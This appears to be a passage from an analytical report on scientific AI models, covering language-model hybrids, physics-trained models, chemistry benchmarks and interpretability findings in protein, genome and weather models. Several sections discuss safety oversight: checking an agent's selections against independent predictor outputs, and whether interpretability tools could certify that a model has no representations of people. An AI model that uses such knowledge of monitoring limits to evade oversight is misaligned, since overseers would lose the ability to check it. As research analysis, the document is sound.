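In the loosest arrangement, a language model uses as a tool a physical-data model, which starts from random weights and learns from measurements or simulations of nature, with no human prose. Claude Science, which Anthropic announced in *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026), works this way. The Next Web's *Anthropic launches Claude Science, an AI workbench for the lab* (2026) describes it as an app that runs the ordinary Claude models, not a new one. DIGIT reports that it can connect to Evo 2, a model of DNA, and to Boltz-2 and OpenFold3, which predict the structures of molecular complexes. A scientist asks a question in English, Claude sends a sequence to one of these models, and the model returns a prediction for Claude to interpret. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* describes a similar arrangement, a plugin that links OpenAI's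 models to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources, and The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* lists AlphaFold among them.

In this arrangement, only the language model, Claude, has learned from human prose. A biologist can run OpenFold3 without Claude and get the same structure from the same input.

Developers can also give a scientific model a little human language directly. ESM3, a protein language model, handles a protein's sequence, structure and function together, and its users can describe the function they want with keywords. The keywords come from databases where biologists record what proteins do, so ESM3 has learned from human labels, though not from sentences. It still counts as a physical-data model, because its training data contained no prose. Users can leave the keywords out, but training on them helped shape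 the weights, and nobody can remove that influence without retraining the model. It is less clear how much such labels could teach a model about people, since a label such as "kinase" reflects how biologists classify proteins but not what any particular biologist believes or wants.

BioReason joins two complete networks, the DNA model Evo 2 and a language model. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) explains that a frozen copy of Evo 2 encodes the DNA, and a small projection layer converts its internal activations into a form that the language model can accept alongside ordinary words. The language model then reasons in English about which disease a mutation might cause. BioReason's successor, described in Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro*, does the same for protein function by joining ESM3 to the language model Qwen3. The encoder can be detached because it existed before the join and training left it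 unchanged, but the system cannot produce an answer without the language model.

A language model connected to a biological model can make little use of the biological data. Fang, Fesser and colleagues (2026) tested six systems that combine the two kinds of input in *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?* One of them, BioReason, receives the gene's name and a written description of its biological pathway, along with activations from Evo 2. When the researchers shuffled the DNA, BioReason's accuracy at predicting diseases stayed at 84.7%. When they paired one patient's DNA data with text for a different case that supported a different answer, BioReason's answer matched the text 97.9% of the time. A simple probe could predict the diseases from Evo 2's activations, so the language model mostly failed to use information that was available to it. BioReason-Pro behaved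 similarly.

This is a fault of these two systems and their training rather than of the design. ChatNT also connects a DNA encoder to a language model, but it receives no description of the gene that it could use instead of the sequence. When Fang and colleagues shuffled the sequence, its accuracy at recognising one kind of DNA signal fell from 98.8% to 50.2%, about the level of a coin toss. Prot2Text-V2, which describes proteins, followed the sequence over a conflicting protein name in 97% of cases. Still, the BioReason result shows that adding an encoder for physical data does not guarantee that a system's answers depend on that data, because the language model may answer from the words alone.

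With adapters, the language model itself processes the measurements. Engineers freeze its original weights and train a small set of added ones. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) used adapters to make a language model forecast time series, sequences of numbers such as hourly temperatures. After 128 training steps, the adapted model had an error of 20.1 on a standard score for probabilistic forecasts, compared with 154.5 for a network of the same design that started from random weights. By step 4,096 the errors were similar, so learning from text had sped up training without improving the final forecasts.

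The adapter, the scientific part of this system, only makes small corrections to the language model, so the forecaster cannot work without that model. An engineer who removes the adapter gets the original language model back, including everything it learned about people.

The tightest way to combine a language model with a scientific one is to continue training the language model's own weights on scientific data. Cell2Sentence-Scale (C2S-Scale) is a well-documented example. A laboratory can measure how active each gene is in a single cell, and the developers turn the result into a "cell sentence", a list of gene names from most to least active. According to the van Dijk Lab's *C2S-Scale-Gemma-27B model card*, they fine-tuned Gemma 2, a Google language model with 27 billion parameters, on cell sentences from more than 57 million human and mouse cells. The resulting model takes in and produces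 text. It can name a cell's type, write a new cell sentence or summarise a group of cells in English.

Many tumours escape the immune system because their cells display too few of the signals that immune cells recognise. *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* (Azizi and Perozzi, 2025) describes a search for a drug that would increase this display only where a little interferon, an immune-signalling protein, was already present. The researchers used C2S-Scale to simulate the effects of more than 4,000 drugs with and without that immune context. The model picked out silmitasertib, which no published work had explicitly linked to this effect. In laboratory tests on a type of human cell absent from the training data, silmitasertib did not raise the display alone, but it did so by roughly 50% when combined with low-dose interferon. Smaller versions of the model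 had failed to distinguish between the two contexts.

Unlike BioReason, C2S-Scale depends on its biological data. Fang and colleagues found that its accuracy at naming cell types fell from 44.6% to 35.1% when they shuffled the order of the genes. When a cell sentence conflicted with a description of another cell type, the model followed the cell sentence 93.7% of the time. But its biological and linguistic parts can't be separated, because the same weights that were trained on human writing now predict cells.

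NatureLM also puts molecules, proteins, RNA and materials into a language model as sequences, and its users state each task as an instruction in English. Li and colleagues object to this use of English. They argue that text is so much more plentiful than molecular data that a model may rely on general patterns of language, and that a network of fixed size has to give up some of its capacity for molecules to stay fluent. LOGOS therefore starts from a language model's weights but drops English as the working language. Its developers support the third view in an unusual way, since they want what a network gains by learning from people but have little use for its ability to converse.

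Real systems often mix these methods. *S1-Omni* (2026) describes a model built around a vision-language network that reads instructions, molecules, spectra and images. For some tasks, the network passes its internal state to a separate decoder that produces coordinates or probabilities. To predict which parts of a protein are active, the model also uses features from ESM2, a predecessor of ESM3 trained on protein sequences.

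### Models that learn from physics

Polymathic AI, a research collaboration that began in 2023, has tried the opposite. Tompa's *Building an AI That Understands the Universe* traces the idea to a physics conference where people were excited about chatbots solving major scientific problems. The astrophysicist Shirley Ho, who now leads the project, wondered how chatbots could do that when they had learned only from text, web images and videos. She proposed building large generative models for science instead.

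Her colleague Miles Cranmer told Quanta Magazine, in *The Physicist Working to Build Science-Literate AI*, that some of the group wanted a language model for astrophysics, but he doubted that a network that was bad with numbers could simulate massive fluid systems. The form of the data is also a problem. A single snapshot of a fluid on a grid with 256 points along each side contains nearly 17 million values for every quantity, such as pressure, and writing them all out as digits for a network would be very wasteful.

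Polymathic AI released two large models in 2025, Walrus and AION-1. The Simons Foundation's *These New AI Models Are Trained on Physics, Not Words* describes Walrus, which predicts how fluids and similar systems change over time. It learned from 15 terabytes of data on 19 physical scenarios, including merging neutron stars, sound waves and layers of the Earth's atmosphere. AION-1 learned from more than 200 million observations of stars, quasars and galaxies from five large sky surveys. It can estimate a galaxy's distance and mass, or extract more information from a blurred image. More recent work covers the active regions of the sun and the effects of mutations.

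Cranmer thinks chatbots can handle unfamiliar questions because they were trained on so many kinds of text that few questions are really new to them. A model trained on many kinds of physics might likewise need only a handful of experiments to adapt to a new problem. *Building an AI Polymath* (Ho, 2026) reports some evidence for this from small and medium-sized tests, in which training on biological fluids or ocean simulations improved a model's predictions in aerodynamics and astrophysics. If this also works at larger scale, it would weaken Shah's argument, because developers would have a source of general scientific skill other than people.

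However, Ho still sees a role for language. Every telescope and sensor produces data in its own format, so she proposes that a language model read the notes on how an instrument works and compress them into extra inputs for the scientific model. She also calls for systems that deeply integrate reasoning in language with scientific data, and says current techniques for merging models are not good enough for this. She objects to models trained *only* on human media. Ho, who leads the most prominent programme for training on physics, therefore shares much of the third view's forecast.

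### What happens when they compete

The most direct comparison comes from chemistry. *General-purpose foundation models surpass specialized ones on chemical property prediction tasks* (Ostarkov, Semakin and colleagues, 2026) compares general language models with eleven chemistry models, most of them trained on large collections of molecular structures. For each of six properties, the researchers drew 100 molecules at random, gave the models the measured values for 60, and asked them to predict the values for the other 40. They trained the chemistry models further on the 60 examples, but gave the general models the examples as a list in the prompt. They repeated each test with 15 different splits.

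OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better than the best chemistry model on five of the six properties. The score for these five, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.97 against 0.63 on the energy released when a molecule dissolves in water, 0.85 against 0.53 on an electronic energy level, and 0.60 against 0.28 on how readily a molecule dissolves in fat. The chemistry models did better in all 15 repeats on the sixth property, whether a molecule blocks an enzyme called BACE1. Ostarkov and colleagues suggest that this is because the databases used to train such models consist largely of molecules that matter in biochemistry.

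They compare training on molecular structures alone to training a language model on a list of words with no sentences. A network trained on structures learns which molecules exist, but not what they do. Human writing contains both the measured properties of many molecules and the laws that relate them.

With 1,000 known values for the electronic energy level, GPT-6 Astra was only slightly ahead, scoring 0.93 to the best chemistry model's 0.91. With 10,000 values, one chemistry model reached 0.97. The researchers did not test GPT-6 Astra with 10,000, and note that lists this long become impractical to reason through in a prompt. This resembles the time series result, where a network with random starting weights caught up after enough training. Learning from text seems to help most when measurements are scarce, as they usually are in chemistry but not in weather forecasting.

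There are two reasons to be careful with these figures. First, Ostarkov and colleagues also tested the general models with known values shuffled among the molecules, and the models still predicted surprisingly well. They may have ignored the shuffled values and reasoned from the structures, or they may have remembered the answers, since all six datasets are public. The researchers suspected memorization most in Claude Opus 5.5. Remembered answers are of no use for a molecule that nobody has measured. Second, the chemistry models were weak baselines on some tasks. On the energy of dissolving, a network pretrained on tables of data scored 0.86 using descriptors that chemists designed by hand, while the best chemistry model scored 0.63. Some of GPT-6 Astra's lead therefore reflects how little these particular chemistry models had learned.

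The evidence is thinner for proteins. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026) tested general models on bare amino-acid sequences, with tasks that included locating known functional regions and identifying when a mutation had disabled an enzyme. The models did far better than chance on every task, though they stated their errors as confidently as their correct answers. The experiment included no specialised protein tools, so it shows that general models have this ability but not that they could replace those tools.

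Models that combine a language model with scientific training have done well against both general language models and specialised scientific models. *S1-Omni* reports better results than GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 16 of 18 tests of how the body handles a drug, and results that match or exceed those of specialised models on several of them. Both general models are now out of date. SciReasoner, a reasoning model for several sciences, came first on 67 of 86 tasks in *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (2026). On one of them, predicting whether a molecule acts against HIV, its accuracy was 92%, against 81% for a specialised molecular model. In single-cell biology, *Towards Applying Large Language Models to Complement Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) describes the Cell2Sentence models as competitive with scGPT,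 which learned from cell data without any English, but says their special training is expensive. The developers of C2S-Scale go further, saying it surpasses the specialised single-cell models.

None of these comparisons includes a model like Walrus or a weather-forecasting model. The best results supporting the third view come from fields where an object can be written on a line of text, such as a small molecule or a list of genes.

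### The position in late 2026

Language models have spread unevenly through the sciences. The table lists prominent models in each field and whether each started from a network already trained on human language.

| Field | Prominent models | Language-pretrained backbone? |
|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | AlphaFold 3, Boltz-2, OpenFold3 | No |
| Protein design and function | ESM3; BioReason-Pro | No for ESM3, which accepts keywords; yes for BioReason-Pro |
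| DNA | Evo 2; BioReason | No for Evo 2; yes for BioReason |
| Single cells | scGPT; C2S-Scale | No for scGPT; yes for C2S-Scale |
| Properties of small molecules | GPT-6 Astra with few measurements; specialised models such as ChemFM-1B with thousands | Yes for GPT-6 Astra; no for ChemFM-1B |
| New crystalline materials | GNoME | No |
| Weather | AIFS | No |
| Fluids and astronomy | Walrus, AION-1 | No |
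| Mathematics | General models from OpenAI and others | Yes |

AIFS, the machine-learning forecaster of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, learns from decades of weather records. GNoME, from Google DeepMind, searches for stable crystals and has proposed 2.2 million. Models trained on physical data still lead when the task is to predict a structure or a field of numbers and data are plentiful. Language-pretrained models have caught up or moved ahead when data are scarce or the answer depends on knowledge that scientists have written down.

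Language models have gone furthest in mathematics. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how tightly waves can concentrate. The result implies Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Human mathematicians had proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions only the year before. The models found the proof on 18 October, a version in the proof-checking language Lean was ready the next day, and OpenAI published both on 26 October.

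This is better evidence for Shah's argument than the results in chemistry. GPT-6 Astra may have predicted properties well because it had read about the molecules, but nobody had written down a proof of the local smoothing conjecture. The models must have used more general skills, which they could have learned from human writing. Mathematics is also one of the subjects to which Hubinger wanted to confine his STEM AI, and because a theorem about waves doesn't refer to people, one might have expected a system that knows nothing of people to do well there first. However, a model can practise on proofs that a computer checks and make progress in mathematics by reasoning alone, whereas forecasting the weather requires measurements of the atmosphere.

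### Components and whole systems

The claim that scientific AI will be built on language models can be about components or whole systems. The claim about components is that a network that folds proteins or forecasts storms will itself start from a language model's weights, and about half of the rows in the table are evidence against it. The claim about systems is much weaker. It requires only that there be a language model somewhere between the scientist's question and the result, which is already true for anyone who runs Boltz-2 through Claude Science.

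The second should also become more widely true. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that models such as AlphaFold 3 and GNoME are strong predictors that help narrow a search, but not autonomous scientists. Somebody still has to choose the question, decide which candidates to test and explain the results. Those jobs involve reading papers and writing for other people, so a developer who wants to automate them will almost certainly use a language model. *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025) predicts a shift towards autonomous agents that run experiments, check the results and add them to a growing body of knowledge. *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a step in this direction, in which Anthropic used its Mythos and Opus models to design minibinders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target.

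This difference affects how much safety separation can provide. Suppose an agent runs a structure predictor on 1,000 candidate drugs and recommends five. The predictor has learned nothing about people, which is a reason to trust each of the 1,000 structures. It is no reason to trust the choice of five, because the agent made that choice and has learned a great deal about the people who will read its report. If the laboratory keeps all 1,000 predictions, someone can check the selection against them. That check is possible only because the predictor and the agent are separate. In C2S-Scale, the same network predicts a drug's effect and writes the explanation, so every output comes from a component that has learned about people, and there is no independent prediction to check against.

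Language models can also influence a component without becoming part of it. Ho wants to expand Polymathic AI's training data in stages, first with datasets that experts choose and later with automated methods. In the last stage, language models would help to map the scientific literature, and the map would help guide which datasets to add next. A model trained this way could still start from random weights and learn only from measurements, but the choice of its training data would depend partly on a system that had learned from people.

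## What has been found inside protein, genome and molecular models

If any AI system now in use has learned nothing about people, it is probably one trained only on proteins, genomes or molecules. Several research groups have looked inside such models for knowledge of biology and chemistry. Their results are good evidence of what the models have learned about those subjects, but much weaker evidence of what else they might have learned.

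### Features in protein models

ESM-2, a family of protein language models, has received much of this attention. Its training hides some of the amino acids in a protein, and the network learns to predict them from the rest. A single neuron in such a network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to say what the neuron represents. A sparse autoencoder deals with this by rewriting the network's activations as a sum of a few items from a long list:

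x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the set of activations at one amino acid and b is a constant. Each dᵢ is a fixed pattern of activations that stands for one feature, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature. Training keeps most strengths at zero, so only a few features are active at each amino acid.

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, applied this to the smallest ESM-2, which has 8 million parameters. At each of its six layers they expanded 320 neurons into 10,240 features. To find out what the features responded to, they compared them with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which curators record what biologists know about each protein. A feature counted as a match if its F1 score for some concept was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins. Up to 2,548 features in a layer passed, and they covered up to 143 concepts. No layer had more than 46 neurons that passed, and these covered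 only 15. (*From conservation scores to language models*, a later review, gives 2,309 features instead of 2,548.)

Some of the features are very specific. One fires on the same two positions in all 45 tyrosine recombinases in the test set, which are enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. Another picks out one family of barrel-shaped bacterial proteins with an F1 score of 0.998, while two related features respond to such barrels more broadly. Others mark zinc fingers, disulfide bonds and different parts of the site where kinases bind their targets. One feature was active on a protein whose Swiss-Prot entry did not list a short motif called a Nudix box, and a second database confirmed that the motif was there.

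Simon and Zou also shuffled the weights of ESM-2 and trained new sparse autoencoders on the scrambled network. These had hundreds of features for individual amino acids but none that matched a biological concept, so the biological features reflect what ESM-2 had learned. At least some of these biological features also affect its predictions. Collagen has a glycine at every third position, and three features follow this pattern. When they strengthened these features at one glycine, ESM-2 gave a higher probability to another glycine three positions along.

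Researchers have since applied the method to much larger models. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extended it to the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, which underlies the structure predictor ESMFold, and used features to control properties of the predicted structures. In another group's work, the features most often tracked a protein's family and certain functions, such as metabolic processes, according to MIT CSAIL's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*. Biohub (2026), a non-profit research organisation, trained a newer model, ESMC, on about 2.8 billion sequences. Its largest version has 6 billion parameters. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes the model's sparse autoencoder, which has 16,384 features, exactly 64 of which are active at each amino acid.

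A protein model can contain all this without representing why proteins behave as they do. *AI for Biologists*, a review by Cai, Kleist and colleagues (2026), concludes that biological models capture statistical patterns well, including which amino acids touch in the folded protein and which mutations a protein tolerates. A model can predict the contacts because amino acids that touch tend to mutate together over evolution. But it has no representation of the forces that make the protein fold, and AlphaFold 2 largely fails to predict how a single destabilising mutation disrupts a structure. According to the review, nobody knows for most biological models whether a correct prediction reflects real biology.

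### Genomes and cells

Evo 2, the DNA model that BioReason uses as its encoder, was trained on 9.3 trillion base pairs. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report features for the boundaries between exons and introns (the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and those it cuts out), for the sites where regulatory proteins attach, and for elements of protein structure. Another feature responds to prophages, viral genomes that have inserted themselves into bacterial DNA. The training data contained no labels for any of these.

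*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, later tested the prophage feature independently. The feature fired cleanly in the prophage regions of some genomes but gave a noisy or misplaced signal in others. The feature's average score was 0.636, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2. A feature's label therefore describes what the feature usually does, and may fit badly on genomes that the people who wrote the label didn't examine.

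Evo 2 can also infer from a DNA sequence which "stop" signals its source organism uses to end a protein. Most organisms use three, but some bacteria use only two of them and some ciliates, a group of single-celled organisms, use only one. When Brixi and colleagues inserted stop signals into genes from different species, the model's predictions showed that it distinguished all three systems, though for the ciliates it needed between 4,000 and 8,000 bases of surrounding DNA. Andreas's network similarly worked out from a few statements what kind of author had written an article. Models trained on physical data can evidently also infer what kind of source their data came from, which for Evo 2 is a kind of cell.

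Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, extracted more than 107,000 features from Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. The features reflected which genes work in the same pathway and which proteins interact. Kendiukhov also tested whether the models had learned which genes control which others, and found evidence of this for only 3 of 48 transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off. Using data from several tissues raised the number to 5. The models learned which genes are active together but little about why. A model that learns so little about the causes at work inside a cell seems unlikely to have learned about more distant causes of its data, such as the biologist who chose the cell.

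### What molecules teach a chemical model

A chemical language model learns from molecules written as strings of characters in SMILES notation, in which ethanol is "CCO". Sieben and Zimmermann (2026), in *Does Pretraining Teach Chemical Language Models Chemistry?*, trained a series of these models, each with 41.4 million parameters, and tested them on 64 datasets of molecular properties. A simpler program that used standard chemical fingerprints and 217 computed properties did better overall than both the trained models and identical untrained networks.

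The most successful models had learned to predict those 217 properties from a molecule's string. A linear probe recovered the properties from their activations with a median R² of 0.82, compared with 0.59 for a model that had only learned to fill in missing characters and 0.34 for the untrained network. An untrained network preserves much of the information in its input, so a successful probe shows that a network learned something only if it beats this baseline.

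Sieben and Zimmermann then replaced the molecules in the fill-in-the-blank training with English Wikipedia articles, split up by the same rules they used for SMILES. This recovered much of the benefit of training on molecules, particularly for predicting activity against HIV, partly because training on almost anything leaves a network with better-scaled weights than random ones. This effect alone accounted for 8% to 28% of the gain on most tasks. Training on real molecules did matter for predicting toxicity and for BACE1, the enzyme on which specialised chemistry models beat GPT-6 Astra.

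The Wikipedia result also complicates the argument for building scientific AI on language models. A network can benefit from training on human text for reasons unrelated to its subject, so a better score afterwards is not evidence that knowledge of people helped. Sieben and Zimmermann caution that much larger models or other designs might behave differently. The result applies least to models such as GPT-6 Astra, which can use chemistry facts they have read.

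### Fifty-nine models of matter

Sparse autoencoders examine one model at a time. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares 59 models to test whether different scientific models represent the same things in similar ways. Their inputs include molecules written as strings, the three-dimensional positions of atoms, and protein sequences or structures. Three are general language models, each tested in three versions.

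The researchers gave the models up to 50,000 structures from each of several datasets and recorded the activations of the last hidden layer. They then compared which structures each model represents as similar, because the activations in one model have no fixed relation to those in another. For example, if one model places benzene near toluene and phenol, the comparison tests whether another model does too.

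Their main measure is called centered kernel nearest-neighbor alignment (CKNNA). Let Kᵢⱼ be the similarity of structures i and j in the first model, measured as the inner product of their activations minus the average over all pairs, and let Lᵢⱼ be the same for the second model. Let αᵢⱼ be 1 if j is among the 25 nearest neighbours of i in both models, and 0 otherwise. Then

A(K, L) = Σ αᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ, and CKNNA = A(K, L) / √(A(K, K) × A(L, L)).

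The score is 1 if the two models match completely in which structures are close and how close they are, and 0 if they have no neighbours in common. A second measure, distance correlation, compares the distances between all pairs of structures, not only close ones, and gave similar results.

Models with very different inputs were noticeably aligned. On small molecules, alignment scores between string-based models and models of atomic positions were lower than scores within either group, but higher than the best scores earlier researchers had found between language and vision models. Protein sequence models and protein structure models were nearly twice as aligned as the best cross-group pairs for small molecules.

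The more accurately a model predicted the energy of a material, the more closely it also resembled the most accurate model, Meta's UMA Medium. Edamadaka and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are converging on a common representation of physical reality. Shared training data could explain part of the trend, though. On familiar materials, they found that two models of different designs trained on the same dataset were more alike than two models of the same design trained on different datasets. Many of the models, including UMA, had trained on the dataset used for this comparison. But shared data can't explain the whole trend, which also appears among models that have the same design and training data and differ only in size. The 59 models also include eleven versions of one design and eight of another, so the number is less impressive than it looks.

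The pattern changed on structures far from the training data. The researchers gave models trained on inorganic materials a set of large, varied molecules unlike anything in their training, and used a measure called information imbalance to see how much the models' representations contained. It takes each structure's nearest neighbour in one model and finds that neighbour's rank in the other. The average rank, divided by the number of structures and doubled, is near 0 if the first model's neighbours predict the second's, and near 1 if they are no better than random. On familiar materials, weak models scored high because each had learned something different. On the unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the models scored low but predicted energies badly. They represented the molecules in much the same poor way, leaving out what distinguishes one large molecule from another, and a model's design now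 mattered more than its training data.

This result is relevant to MIRI's expectation that a system trained only on medical facts would eventually infer the people behind them. The materials models in this study couldn't generalize to unfamiliar molecules, which is a far smaller step than inferring that chemists exist. However, MIRI's prediction was about a much more capable model, which might do better.

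The language models were DeepSeek R1 (in a version distilled into a smaller network), Qwen3 and GPT OSS. When given SMILES strings, they aligned strongly with the string-based chemistry models, and they aligned with the models of atomic positions about as well as the string-based models did. When given lists of atomic coordinates, their representations were close to noise. A possible reason is that Qwen3, in its written reasoning, mistook the list of atoms for a badly formed SMILES string.

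The study does not measure what models know about people, because it compares only how they represent the structures in the test, all of which were molecules, materials or proteins. The language models had learned a great deal about people from human writing, but this did not stop them from aligning with the chemistry models or show up in the scores. Two models could represent benzene in the same way even if one understands chemists and the other has never encountered any information about them.

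### Which species, which proteins

People decide what goes into these datasets. Biologists have sequenced humans, crops, laboratory animals and disease-causing bacteria far more thoroughly than most other life. The Protein Data Bank, from which AlphaFold learned, grew from 7 structures in 1971 to more than 250,000, but it contains only proteins that researchers wanted to study and could crystallise or image by other means. Cai and colleagues note that differences in equipment and processing can leave strong patterns in single-cell data that have nothing to do with the cells.

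Which organisms biologists choose to sequence affects what a protein language model predicts. Biologists use the probability that a model gives a protein to estimate how well the protein works. According to Cai and colleagues, Ding and Steinhardt found in *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling across the tree of life* (2024) that this probability partly reflects how often people have sampled related sequences. Suppose leucine and isoleucine work equally well at some position, but biologists have sequenced 900 relatives with leucine and 100 with isoleucine. A model that learned these frequencies would rate leucine nine times as likely. A biologist might then conclude that a change to isoleucine does harm, when the model has only learned which organisms were sequenced more often. Database curators group near-identical sequences before training, which reduces the problem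 but doesn't remove it.

Humans left this trace, but it records history and, like the weekly cycle in pollution, contains very little about anyone's mind.

Evo 2's developers deliberately left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of its training data. They confirmed that this made the model poor at predicting such viruses' genomes. Its scores for mutations in the proteins of viruses that infect humans had no correlation with how well those proteins worked. But nothing in training rewarded Evo 2 for detecting that a group of viruses was missing, let alone for inferring that someone had removed them.

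People can put much more into a sequence than a sampling bias. Brixi and colleagues used Evo 2, guided by other models, to design DNA whose pattern of accessible and inaccessible regions spells out messages in Morse code. As laboratories add more engineered sequences to public databases, later models will train on more of them. That would strengthen the human traces in the data, and it is the most likely way for it to become useful for models to represent designers.

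### Looking for agent variables

None of these studies tested a model for agent variables, and the review by Cai and colleagues mentions no such test. The lack of a finding is therefore weak evidence that these models have no such variables.

A test would not be hard to design. Researchers could collect proteins that several laboratories had altered for known purposes, such as making an enzyme survive heat, and train a probe on ESMC's activations to identify the laboratory or the purpose. They would also need to run the same probe on an untrained network, as the chemistry results show. Even if the probe clearly succeeded, the model might only be detecting a laboratory's standard insertions, which would be a human trace. To show an agent variable, researchers would have to find an internal quantity that is active for different proteins that engineers had altered for the same purpose, even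 when the alterations have little in common, and show that changing it alters the model's predictions accordingly. Heat resistance would be a poor choice for this last test, because a model could represent it as a property of the protein without representing anyone who wanted it.

Knowledge of agents could reduce a predictor's loss by at most I(A; Y | X), which is tiny for natural proteins. This is a much better reason to expect no agent variables than the fact that interpretability studies have not reported any. A network with 8 million parameters has little capacity for variables that improve its predictions so slightly. The argument is weaker for the largest models and for any model whose training data include many engineered sequences.

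Existing tools might also miss an agent variable if one existed, because they describe features in terms of known biology. Swiss-Prot concepts accounted for less than a fifth of the features that Simon and Zou found. For a sample of 1,200 features, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet examples of proteins that activated each feature, along with Swiss-Prot's information about those proteins, and asked it to describe the feature. Claude then used its descriptions to predict how active the features would be on other proteins, and the median correlation with the true values was 0.72. That is a good result for biology, but a language model given only biological facts about a protein will nearly always describe a feature in biological terms.

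For example, laboratories often attach six histidines in a row to a protein to make it easier to purify. If a feature responded to these sequences, a language model might well label it "histidine-rich region". The label would be correct, but readers could not tell from it that laboratories had added the histidines. A label based on the date of the experiment or the name of the laboratory might reveal this, but only if somebody thought to include those facts.

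Other features may never receive a description. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested a more efficient way to find the interpretable features of Boltz-1, the predecessor of Boltz-2. It evaluated about 4.4 times fewer features for each interpretable one it found, but it recovered only just over half of the interpretable features. The paper also points out that the usual method does not separate how clear a feature is from how well the language model explains it. A feature can therefore score badly because the language model failed to identify what it represents.

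Under Garrabrant's proposal, an overseer would allow thought about physics and forbid all thought about people. An overseer with a sparse autoencoder can confirm that a protein model represents binding sites, because Swiss-Prot lists the locations of many of them. To certify that the model represents no people, the overseer would also have to account for unlabelled features and any part of the network's activity that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

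## Weather and Earth-observation models and the human activity in their data

Weather and satellite records contain many more traces of human activity than protein and molecular data, which contain few, because people warm and pollute the air, build on the land and decide where to take measurements. If networks learn anything about people from physical data alone, researchers should expect to find it in models of the Earth.

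Such a finding could belong to any of four grades. From lowest to highest, they are a human trace, an agent variable, theory of mind and situational awareness.

### How people get into the weather record

Most AI weather models learn from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather on a regular grid. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2020) describes each map in a reanalysis as a blend of observations and a short forecast. The leading training set is ECMWF's ERA5, which has a map for every hour since 1940, with grid points about 31 kilometres apart.

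Bell (2026), in *Reanalysis methods at ECMWF*, explains how ECMWF makes these maps. A physical simulation first produces a short forecast, the "first guess". ECMWF compares this with measurements from weather stations, ships, buoys, balloons, aircraft and satellites, and then looks for the state of the atmosphere that best fits both. Leaving out the corrections for biased instruments, that means minimising

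J(x) = (x − x_b)ᵀ B⁻¹ (x − x_b) + (y − h(x))ᵀ R⁻¹ (y − h(x)).

Here x is a possible state of the atmosphere, x_b is the first guess and y is the set of observations. The function h(x) gives what the instruments would have measured in state x, and B and R describe the errors that ECMWF expects in the guess and in the observations. Suppose the first guess for a town is 10°C, with a typical error of 1°C, and a thermometer with a typical error of 0.5°C reads 12°C. The minimum is then at 11.6°C. If there were no instruments in or near the town, the map would show 10°C.

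Human choices about where to measure therefore affect ERA5. It uses about 17,000 observations a day for 1940 and 26 million a day for 2021. Airliners supply some of the most valuable ones. When airlines cancelled flights in March 2020, aircraft observations fell within three weeks by 65% over Europe and about 42% worldwide, according to ECMWF's *Drop in aircraft observations could have impact on weather forecasts* (2020). In an earlier test, leaving out all aircraft data made short-range forecasts of wind and temperature at cruising altitude up to 15% worse. *COVID-19 pandemic imperils weather forecast* found that forecasts of surface weather also deteriorated that spring over regions with busy air traffic, such as North America and southeast China.

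People also change the weather itself. ERA5's simulation takes changing levels of greenhouse gases and aerosols as inputs, and the thermometer readings it uses include the resulting warming. Cities hold heat, and irrigated fields make the air above them cooler and more humid. Bell says that ERA5's successor, ERA6, will introduce a separate description of urban land, so ERA5 has to get a city's extra warmth mainly from the observations.

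The working week appears most clearly in emissions. *Global Gridded Daily CO₂ Emissions* (2021) found that the average grid cell emitted 303 kilograms less carbon per day at weekends than on weekdays in 2019, and 248 kilograms less in 2020, when lockdowns had already reduced commuting. The difference was larger in developed regions and followed emissions from ground transport. *A Machine Learning–Based Surrogate EKMA Framework for Diagnosing Urban Ozone Formation Regimes* (2026) reports that daytime ozone in Los Angeles instead rises at weekends, which is consistent with a fall in the nitrogen oxides that help to destroy it. A network could learn all of these traces of human activity without representing a driver or a pilot.

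### Inside AI weather models

In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) examined GraphCast, a DeepMind model with 36.7 million parameters trained on about 40 years of ERA5 data. GraphCast represents the atmosphere at 40,962 points on a mesh around the globe and passes information between them in 16 rounds. MacMillan and Ouellette recorded the 512 activations at each point after the eighth round, then trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct them using at most 32 of 4,096 features at each point.

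One feature tracked tropical cyclones in every major ocean basin. As a detector, it had an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. Strengthening or weakening the feature during forecasts of Hurricane Ida did the same to the predicted storm, though the largest boost produced a physically impossible one. Other features marked rainforests, hot deserts and the tropical rain belt.

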